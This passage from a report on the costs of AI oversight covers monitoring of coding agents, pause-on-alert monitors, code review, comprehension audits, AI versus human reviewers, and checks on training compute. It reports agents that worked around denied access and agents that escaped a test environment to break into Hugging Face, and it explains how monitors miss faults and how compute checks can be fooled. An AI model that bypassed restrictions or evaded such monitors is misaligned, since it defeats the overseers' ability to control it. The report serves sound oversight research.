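If the second check costs 60 cents a case, as Wang and colleagues' automated audits did, it adds $30,000 to daily costs and saves about $400,000 in labour. Human attention then stops being the limit, as long as the developer can trust an AI system to dismiss about 49,000 cases a day without human review.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

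OpenAI already uses AI in this way to monitor its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system as of March. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model, read more than 99.9 percent of the agents' traffic. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigned a category and severity level and alerted staff to suspicious cases. OpenAI also used several different monitors, including older models, to check each run.

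Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the agents, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. One person could handle the moderate alerts, about seven a day, at an hour each. Assuming 20 million runs, there was one moderate alert per 20,000 runs. Reading every run, at only five minutes each, would have taken about 2,300 people the full five months.

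A developer that wants a fast response needs more than one person, however few alerts there are. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours a week. With seven alerts a day, the reviewers would spend most of their time waiting. At this volume, the number of staff depends on how quickly someone has to respond and would hardly change if the alerts doubled.

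Some reviews also reduce later work. In one case, an agent that was denied access tried several ways around the restriction before it complied. Staff found that the wording of the agent's standing instructions had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent, though they didn't stop.

The low number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor misses few incidents, and OpenAI told Tarre's readers that it can't yet measure this with confidence in real traffic. The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, but this doesn't show how well it catches incidents that people don't notice. By the rule of three, finding no severe case in 20 million runs implies a true rate below about one in 7 million if the monitor catches all such cases. If it catches only a tenth of them, the upper limit rises to about one in 670,000.

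Public accounts of the March system don't give its cost. OpenAI did publish a cost for the larger system that followed it.

### Stopping an agent in time

The March system reviewed sessions after they ended, so it could help staff investigate and fix a problem but couldn't prevent the action that caused it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a monitor for agents that work alone for long periods. The monitor follows the whole run as it happens and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

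This moves the work of reviewing from a central team to the users, who already know what they asked for. But it interrupts them, and a user who has dismissed many false alarms may not read the next one carefully. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning the monitor to interrupt less often without weakening the protection.

The attack on Hugging Face that month led OpenAI to monitor much more of its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that earlier monitoring focused on internal use and the most advanced training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. From August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more advanced model, Astra, the requirement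 covered every use with tools.

In the new system, cheap classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass whatever seems suspicious to increasingly expensive AI investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

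OpenAI estimates the monitoring overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference being monitored, though this varies substantially by workload. That is far more than Anthropic's 1 percent for screening chats about weapons, but OpenAI's monitors have to follow agents through long runs and look for many kinds of misconduct.

Under the 30-minute rule, slow reviewers no longer let a dangerous run continue, but they make false alarms more expensive. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 processors at $2 an hour each. If a false alarm stops it for two hours, the idle machines cost $40,000, while three people investigating for that time at $100 an hour each cost $600. At these invented prices, a developer should pay for more reviewers than it usually needs if they can clear false alarms even slightly faster.

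According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI said in October that it also reviews a random 5 percent of the activity that the classifiers clear, in case they missed something. An AI reviewer examines the most advanced training runs and internal coding agents directly, without the classifiers, at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened.

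In the hypothetical service, a 5 percent sample would recheck about 5 million exchanges a day. The monitor misses ten harmful exchanges a day, so the sample would contain one of them every two days on average. That is enough to reveal a weak first stage within weeks, if the reviewer recognises the harmful exchanges that stage missed.

The system has worked quickly at least once. In September, a model in training reached the live internet because of a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they had broken into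 Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September incident, because OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened in July.

Some of OpenAI's newer requirements need people to read and think before a run can proceed, however well the monitors work. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as the ones in those industries. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines recommend manual review of training data, tamper-proof records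 of what agents did, and monitors that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

The number of safety cases depends on how many runs a developer starts, so it stays small compared with the number of flags. But each safety case takes experts far longer than five minutes, and the run cannot continue until they finish, so a shortage of reviewers delays the run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

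### Reviewing the code that AI writes

Developers also have to check the quality of their agents' work, even when no agent has misbehaved. Software companies traditionally check the quality of code through code review, in which a programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it goes into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company over 28 months. In June 2025, the company set out to use AI to double the number of changes each engineer completed, and it reached that target after ten months. By then, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

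The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. In both periods, a person approved about half of all changes without comment.

For every 100 changes at the company in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. People commented on about 65 of them, up from 39, so the total amount of careful human review increased. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

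It is unclear whether this did any harm. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary. The damage may also take longer to appear, or go unnoticed because nobody reads the code. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop, since their measures don't capture hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. They studied a single company, whose unlimited AI tools and many new projects made AI especially likely to raise output.

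Public AI projects show a similar change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined code from 224 organisations on GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183 percent. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use and to 46 percent for the others. These figures describe slightly different groups, but reviewers seem to write about as many comments as before, spread over almost three times as much code. Fewer comments per line could also mean better code, so this is only indirect evidence that reviewers pay less attention.

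Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect human attention to become the limit throughout the economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, computing and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result can't fall as fast because it depends on human time and experience. Growth then depends on how much work people can verify rather than how much AI can do.

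Suppose a report costs $100 to write and $20 to check, so checking is a sixth of the total. If AI cuts the cost of writing to $1, checking makes up 95 percent of the total, and making the writing free would save only another dollar. A company that skips the check cuts its cost from $21 to $1, while its customers or the public bear part of the damage from any mistakes. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies will therefore find it profitable to use work that nobody has verified.

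They also expect a shortage of people who can verify. Experts learn by doing routine work as beginners, and AI is taking over that work. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at finding errors.

The economic argument is a theoretical model whose conclusion depends on verification staying expensive. Checking a single piece of work may stay expensive. But an auditor who wants to know whether a company's work is generally sound can check a random sample, and the sample needed hardly grows when the company produces ten times as much.

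### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose using such samples to test whether the people at an AI company still understand what their AI systems produce. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. This work may consist of hundreds of code changes by many agents, and whoever directed it and accepted the results is responsible for all of it.

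The auditors first study the work without telling the staff responsible for it. They then call a meeting at short notice, so nobody has time to study for it. The meeting is like a doctoral oral exam and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. The staff have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the experiments found. They may use AI to find and display documents but not to answer questions. At least one of them must be able to answer adequately on each important aspect. They don't have to explain what happens inside a model to make it behave as it does, because nobody in the field knows.

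The auditors then grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has shown that it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything. Individuals don't face discipline, since discipline would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

If 25 percent of a company's projects would fail, auditing 17 randomly chosen projects each quarter gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, by the same sample-size formula that applies to transcripts. The same chance requires 44 audits if 10 percent would fail, and 90 if 5 percent would. These numbers assume that the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 70 percent of failures, the first case would require 24 audits instead of 17.

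Under the proposal, a pilot of 22 audits over three months would take two full-time auditors an estimated total of 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150 hours, excluding onboarding and setting up access. That is about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit. At $100 an hour, each audit would cost about $5,200 and the whole pilot about $115,000, much less than the cheapest outside audit of a developer. The two auditors would need to be as skilled as the six METR employees at Anthropic. Ninety audits a quarter would require about eight such auditors, and finding them may be harder than finding the money.

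Seventeen audits can detect a general loss of understanding, but they will probably miss any one dangerous project. If a company completes 1,000 projects in a quarter, each has a 1.7 percent chance of being audited. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose some projects based on warning signs, such as very little human review. They also expect people to study their agents' work more carefully if it might be audited, and cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

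No frontier developer appears to have tried these audits yet. A pilot that found no problems would be hard to interpret, because the staff might understand their work well or the auditors might be bad at finding gaps. People who thoroughly understand a system can also be wrong about whether it is safe. The audits would mainly show whether people understand what they approve, which would be useful to a company that relies on human approval of its agents' actions.

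### Can AI reviewers replace people?

If AI reviewers were good enough, the shortage of human reviewers wouldn't matter much. AI reviewers can read everything and don't get tired, and a developer can add more of them as quickly as it can add computing power. OpenAI's monitor found incidents that employees might never have noticed.

The best measurements of how AI reviewers compare with people come from scientific publishing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference where papers received an AI review as well as human ones. In a survey of authors and reviewers, 54 percent found the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not. Respondents rated the AI reviews more thorough than the human ones, but 49 percent thought the AI had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught, while 14 percent disagreed. Only about 14 percent said the AI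 review had changed their view of the paper.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Points that only AI reviewers raised were correct 82 percent of the time. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83 percent of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46 percent of the panel's specific criticisms.

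Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two humans and 5.1 percent for a human and an AI. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less new criticism than a human would. AI reviewers probably also miss many of the same faults, although these figures don't measure that directly.

Shared blind spots greatly reduce the value of extra checks. Suppose three checks each miss 20 percent of faults, and half of each check's misses are faults that none of the three can detect. Together they miss just over 10 percent of faults, instead of the 0.8 percent expected if their misses were independent. More checks with the same blind spots cannot bring the total below 10 percent. Adding a reviewer who also misses 20 percent of faults, but whose misses are independent of the checks' misses, would reduce the total to about 2 percent.

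Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason. The risk is greater when the monitor is the same model as the agent it watches, or a closely related one, because the two have learned from much the same data. If the agent doesn't recognise that an action is harmful, the monitor may not either. And if a model ever deliberately worked against its developer, a copy of it might choose not to report it.

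There are still good reasons to use the strongest model as the monitor. A weaker one may not understand what a stronger agent is doing, and the misconduct OpenAI has found so far looks like overeagerness to finish the task, with no sign of plans that a second copy of the model might protect. Koran and colleagues found that adding different models also helps, which supports OpenAI's use of several. A company's older models probably differ less from its newest one than a competitor's models do, but a developer may not want to send its internal records to a competitor.

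Human reviewers have shared faults too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, engineers approved half of all changes without comment, and an inattentive human reviewer may be worse than a good AI one. The strongest argument for keeping people involved is that someone has to find out how much the AI reviewers miss, and asking another AI reviewer doesn't settle this if both have the same blind spots. Bodkin and colleagues hold that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that it is adequate.

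When harm is very rare, people can't find out how much of it the monitor misses just by reading exchanges. In the hypothetical service, the monitor misses ten harmful exchanges a day among the almost 100 million it passes. A person who read 300 of the passed exchanges at random every day would find a harmful one about once every 91 years.

Planted faults are more practical. If staff secretly insert 100 known cases and the AI reviewers catch 90, the true recall for such cases is probably between 83 and 95 percent. Inventing the cases and studying the ten misses takes perhaps a few weeks of staff time. But the result applies only to faults like the planted ones. OpenAI's monitor caught every case in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI cautioned that the test was easier than real use in several respects. Making planted cases as hard to detect as real ones requires people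 who understand both the agents and the monitors well, and developers need the same people to investigate alerts.

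## What does it cost to verify claims about training runs and computing hardware?

Verifying that a developer ran the computation it says it ran can add about 1 percent to the computing cost or multiply it a thousandfold, depending on the method. Without this verification, an auditor's finding that a model is safe is of little use if the company serves its customers a different model or secretly uses some of its chips to train another one.

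| Method | What a successful check shows | Extra computing | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running a random sample | The sampled work matches the developer's records | From about 1 percent, plus the cost of keeping exact records | Works for models with 1 to 2 billion parameters |
| Cryptographic proof | The declared calculation produces the stated result | About 40 to 1,000 times the original computing | Prototypes |
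| Attestation by secure hardware | A genuine chip loaded the declared software | From 1 percent to more than 40 percent | On sale and in use |
| Inspecting chips and measuring power | The chips' logs or power use fit the declared work | Almost none | Prototype sensors for single chips; inspections only a proposal |

### Re-running a sample of the work

The sampling approach comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed it as a way for governments to enforce rules on large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every run, including the training data, settings and checkpoints (intermediate copies of the model). An inspector who found a fingerprint on a chip could ask for the matching transcript and test whether the training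 it records would produce that fingerprint. Shavit ruled out repeating whole runs because that would take as much computing as the original training.

Suppose the developer divides a run into equal segments, each starting from a checkpoint. If an auditor re-runs a random share *s* of them, the added computing cost is about *s*. The chance of catching at least one of *k* independently altered segments is:

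**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ**

Re-running a random 1 percent of a training run's segments has a 9.6 percent chance of catching at least one altered segment if 10 were altered, 63 percent if 100 were and 99.3 percent if 500 were. On a run that cost $100 million, re-running that sample would cost about $1 million. But a 99 percent chance of catching at least one of 10 altered segments would require re-running 37 percent of the work. Small alterations matter because a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

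The developer must also submit fingerprints of the whole run before anyone draws the sample, or it could fix only the segments it knows the auditor will check. *OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme for paid training that follows this order and pays the provider only if every sampled segment passes.

Even then, random sampling can miss some kinds of cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "glue-ing" attacks, in which a developer presents segments of different runs as one continuous run. The segments are genuine and only the few joins between them are false, so a cheap test on every segment is more likely to find the joins than a thorough test on a few segments.

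Shavit also expected that repeated runs would not match exactly. Computers round the results of most calculations, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences in *OPEN-1B* by fixing the order of every operation. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters in 29.5 days on 48 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip. Anyone can repeat a single step of that training on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers.

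The system that lets auditors check a training run exactly made training about five times as expensive as with normal optimised software, not counting the fingerprint of the model that it computes after each step. With fingerprints, it processed 169,400 tokens a second, compared with 1,136,000 for the normal software, so a developer would pay closer to seven times as much.

If the auditor accepts small differences instead, someone has to measure how much honest runs differ. *SciCheck* (2026) measures this with a complete reference run. For models with only 300,000 parameters, the whole procedure cost 1.7 to 2.3 times as much as retraining the model, although re-running the ten sampled segments took about a second. The method is economical only if one reference run can be used for many checks.

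*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a cheaper compromise, a system that computes a quick fingerprint of the model at every update and repeats a random 1 percent of updates on the same machines during training. For a model with 2 billion parameters on two H100s, training took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory. The system caught nearly all substitutions of training data that were large enough to poison a model. However, a disguised program on the developer's own machines signs the records, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable for the research leaderboard they built, but much less so between rival governments.

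Re-running is easier for a finished model's answers. A provider might save money by serving a compressed version of the model it advertises. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that gives a trusted copy of the model the same prompt and random seed, then compares its predictions with the provider's answer. With 300 tokens of output, the test could almost perfectly identify a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The trusted copy only has to read the answer, so checking those 300 tokens would cost about 0.15 cents at Opus 4.7's list price for input, plus the cost of reading the prompt.

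A match shows that the declared work happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. The chips therefore perform more operations than the declared run strictly needs, and a developer could claim that hidden work was part of this surplus.

### Cryptographic proofs

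A cryptographic proof lets an auditor confirm a calculation without repeating it. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters. The developer then writes the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and answers random challenges about them. A false result would almost certainly fail one of the challenges. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", the answers reveal nothing about the parameters or other private data.

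Making the proof takes far longer than the calculation, partly because AI chips are built for fast, imprecise arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic, often on very long numbers (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving a single fine-tuning step (a small training update to a finished model) for a model with 7 billion parameters took about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fitted on one chip only because the software handled the layers one at a time.

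| System and task | Model size (parameters) | Hardware | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM: process 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | One Nvidia A100 | 803 seconds |
| Sable: process 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve: produce one token after a 1,024-token prompt | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | One Nvidia H100 | 58.8 seconds |
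| VeriLoRA: one fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | One Nvidia A100 | 122 to 249 seconds |

The systems differ in what they prove and how well they protect secrets, so their times can't be used to rank them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the cost of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation, so the calculation costs roughly 0.15 cents. A service with a million such requests a day would pay $64,000 a day to prove them all. Proving a random 1 percent would cost $640 a day and add 41 to 50 percent to the computing bill. Re-running the same 1 percent would add only 1 percent.

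Sable also requires the provider to serve a converted version of the model, because it can prove only exact whole-number arithmetic. For one model, the converted version's first choice of next token matched the original's only 86 percent of the time. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak the parameters of a secret model. Sable therefore suits models whose parameters are already public.

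Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the parameters. By default, each proof covers only one token. The time in the table comes from *Maverick* (2026), which also reports that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. Solberg reports that FlashProve can handle about 111 tokens a second when it proves 24 requests together, or roughly nine seconds per request. At an invented price of $2 an hour for an H100, batching cuts the cost of a proof from about 3.3 cents to half a cent. *Maverick* describes a cheaper alternative that adds no work for the server. The user's computer hands the large multiplications to the server and checks the results itself, but it has to store 3.3 gigabytes of data for a model of this size.

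Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Generating a proof with VeriLoRA makes a fine-tuning step take about a thousand times as long. At that ratio, proving every step of a $100 million training run would cost about $100 billion.

Proving something about the finished model takes far less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to the model's parameters and then proves that the model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The computation required doesn't depend on how long training took. Xia and colleagues list 131 seconds for one such audit of a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100. However, the system's developers measured its parts on artificial data and added up the times, so a complete audit could take longer. The score also doesn't show which data the developer used for training.

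### Attestation by secure hardware

Some chips can produce a signed record of the software they have loaded. The chip signs the record with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and an auditor compares the record with the fingerprint of the approved software. The chip also encrypts data so that the data center's owner can't read or change it. Signing takes almost no computation, so the main recurring cost is the slowdown from running the machine in protected mode.

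Measurements of this slowdown vary a lot. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz found in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that H100s processed 4 to 8 percent fewer tokens a second in protected mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that users waited about 21 percent longer for answers from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B and 27 to 30 percent longer with a 30-billion-parameter model.

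Software configuration seems to matter more than the chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential computing on Nvidia's newer B200 reduced output by 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and by 30 to 40 percent with standard settings. With standard settings, a provider would need 43 to 67 percent more machines to serve the same customers. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so an independent test of the lower figure would be useful.

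Attestation is the only one of the four methods that companies can already buy for large models, but an auditor has to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its protections. A signed statement also doesn't cover chips the auditor doesn't know about. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, including attestation. Fifteen use technology already in commercial production, but none is adequate against a government with advanced technical skills that runs the model itself.

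### Inspecting chips and measuring power

Physical inspection can reveal tampering that a chip's own signature would not. In Shavit's plan, inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, or have them sent to a neutral site, to confirm their serial numbers, copy the stored fingerprints and look for damage.

The number of inspections follows from the sample-size formula for rare faults. Suppose 314 of a developer's 100,000 H100s spend a year on a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations, the size above which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. A randomly chosen chip has a 0.3 percent chance of being one of them. If chips save a fingerprint every ten days on average, each of the 314 has a 95 percent chance of having saved one in the past month. About 770 inspections a year then give a 90 percent chance of catching the run within a month of its end.

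For a worldwide estimate, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Monitoring them would take about 232,000 inspections a year and 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. If each inspector cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), the total would be $46 million, or $200 per inspection. Smaller runs are harder to find because they use fewer chips. To detect a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, the developer with 100,000 chips would need 24,300 inspections a year instead of 770.

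Later research has tried to avoid relying on the chip's own records. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded how the current fluctuated during permitted work. A program then raised an alarm whenever the current departed from that pattern. The program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

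That false alarm rate would be far too high for a data centre. With 10,000 chips, it would mean about 27,000 false alarms a day, and spending five minutes on each would take 280 eight-hour shifts. The rate is very uncertain, though, because it is based on a single alarm. Kimpson also used only a small model and didn't test an operator who adapts to the sensor. The recordings of permitted work that set the alarm threshold are another weak point. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to them, the program missed every instance of one kind of hidden training without raising extra false alarms.

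Measuring only total energy reveals much less. The energy a calculation needs depends on the number format, the values and the voltage, so an operator can do the declared work efficiently and use the energy it saves for something else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that an operator of A100s could hide extra work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's declared capacity. In the worst case, energy measurements could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent, because that work could use a faster number format. The limit fell to 5.9 percent under several restrictions, including that the auditor could re-run the declared work at known settings. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, that would still allow hidden work equal to the capacity of 590 chips.

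A meter for the whole building is even easier to fool. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which uses only simulated data, explains that batteries could smooth out the rhythm of training, although a meter on the batteries would show it. Power use is also a poor way to find secret data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which is also what many a factory or cryptocurrency mine draws. The power use of 1,000 H100s would not stand out from outside.

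An agreement could instead limit the connections between groups of chips, so that the groups can't work together on a large training run. Inspectors would then only have to check the cables and network equipment, not what the chips were calculating.

### Fixed costs

A check can cost little compared with what both sides have to spend beforehand. If a new security feature added a hypothetical $100 to the price of a chip, fitting it to ten million chips would cost $1 billion, more than Shavit's inspectors would cost in 20 years. Some chips already in use can't be upgraded, so they would need another form of monitoring until they wear out.

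Records of large training runs also take up a lot of space. The *OPEN-1B* project saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about 850 checkpoints. The same number for a trillion-parameter model, at 12 bytes per parameter, would fill about 10,000 terabytes. Storing them would cost about $200,000 a month, assuming a monthly price of $20 per terabyte.

Protecting secrets could be more expensive than either. Anyone who re-runs part of the training needs the data, the settings and the model, which are among a developer's most valuable assets, so the developer and the auditor would need a secure facility that both trust. Building one for $20 million (again an invented figure) would cost as much as twenty of the 1 percent samples in the earlier example, so several developers could sensibly share one.

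*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests revealing less by having a separate secure processor collect receipts for the work done on each chip and send the auditor only the conclusion, for example that no run exceeded an agreed size. This is still a proposal, and its designers don't yet know how to stop a developer from passing off the results of undeclared computing as training data.

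## How do audit and monitoring budgets compare with the cost of building models?

For a large developer, outside audits cost far less than 1 percent of what it spends building models. Testing a new model probably costs about 1 percent of a training run or less. Monitoring can cost much more. It adds from about 1 percent to more than 20 percent to the cost of the inference it covers, which can come to billions of dollars a year for the largest companies.

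### What to compare the costs with

The comparison depends heavily on which spending is counted. By the earlier estimate, six evaluators working inside a developer for a year cost roughly $3 million. That is 0.6 percent of a $500 million training run. It is also 0.06 percent of what Anthropic spends in a year on serving customers, and 0.025 percent of what it spends in a year on computing for training and research. It is less than a thousandth of a percent of what the big technology companies spend on data centres.

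The narrowest comparison is with one final training run, the run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate its cost as follows:

**cost = operations / (chip's top speed per hour × share of that speed achieved) × price per chip-hour**

Denain and Wu assume an Nvidia chip with a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chip achieves a quarter of that speed and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $225 million. They consider 15 to 35 percent of the top speed and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour plausible, so the run could cost from $120 million to $560 million.

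Developers rarely publish better figures. Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale gives the cost of a training run only as "many millions of dollars", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, which show that the most expensive run cost less than $1 million a decade ago and costs hundreds of millions now, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. The $500 million used here is a round figure within that range.

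Besides final training runs, research and development computing includes experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. Final runs took 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, though these figures have wide margins of error. The cost of an audit is therefore roughly four to ten times larger as a share of spending on final runs than as a share of spending on all research and development computing.

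Anthropic's prospectus provides the best recent figures for a single company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that free use of Claude accounted for at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Doubling the half-year figures gives about $4.8 billion a year for serving paying customers and $12 billion for development.

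Those yearly figures are already too low. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, because Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of that computing at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing under its long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Auditors haven't checked the company's 2026 accounts.

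OpenAI's current spending is less certain. According to Epoch AI, it has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which reached the public through the press, show total costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Half would be $17 billion, about a third of the 2026 commitment, so the figures are consistent.

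Capital spending on data centres is the least suitable comparison. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year, and Epoch AI estimates the total for AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Most of the world's AI computing probably goes to uses other than frontier models, and a data centre lasts for years. Adding capital spending to developers' computing bills would also count the same chips twice, because the cloud companies recover their investment through the rent developers pay.

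Long-term commitments cause a similar problem. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, but only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of the rest extends to 2045. The cost of a yearly audit would look about 13 times smaller relative to the full commitment than to the amount due that year.

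### The comparison

The table pairs each kind of check with the spending it resembles most.

| Check | Cost | Compared with | Share | How firm the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight PaperBench evaluations of one agent | $75,000 | One training run, $500 million | 0.015% | Calculated cost; assumed run |
| Thorough testing of a new model | $5 million | One training run, $500 million | 1% | Both assumed |
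| Level 2 outside audit | $1 million or more | Anthropic's development computing, $12 billion a year | 0.008% or more | Loose estimate; unaudited half-year, partly estimated and doubled |
| Six embedded evaluators for a year | $2.2–3.7 million | The same $12 billion | 0.02–0.03% | Estimated from salaries; as above |
| Screening for weapons requests | $48 million a year | Anthropic's cost of serving customers, $4.8 billion a year | 1% | Anthropic's own overhead figure; unaudited half-year, doubled |
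| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | $2 billion for every $10 billion of inference it covers | The inference it covers | 20% | OpenAI's own estimate |
| METR's and AVERI's recent funding | $78.5 million | Computing at Anthropic and OpenAI, $90 billion a year | 0.09% | Donors' commitments and money raised; one quarter times four, plus OpenAI's commitment |

The first two rows depend on the assumed cost of the run. If the run cost $200 million, thorough testing would be 2.5 percent of that. The $5 million for testing is a guess in line with Cottier's "perhaps millions of dollars a year", and it leaves out research staff who work on the tests full time.

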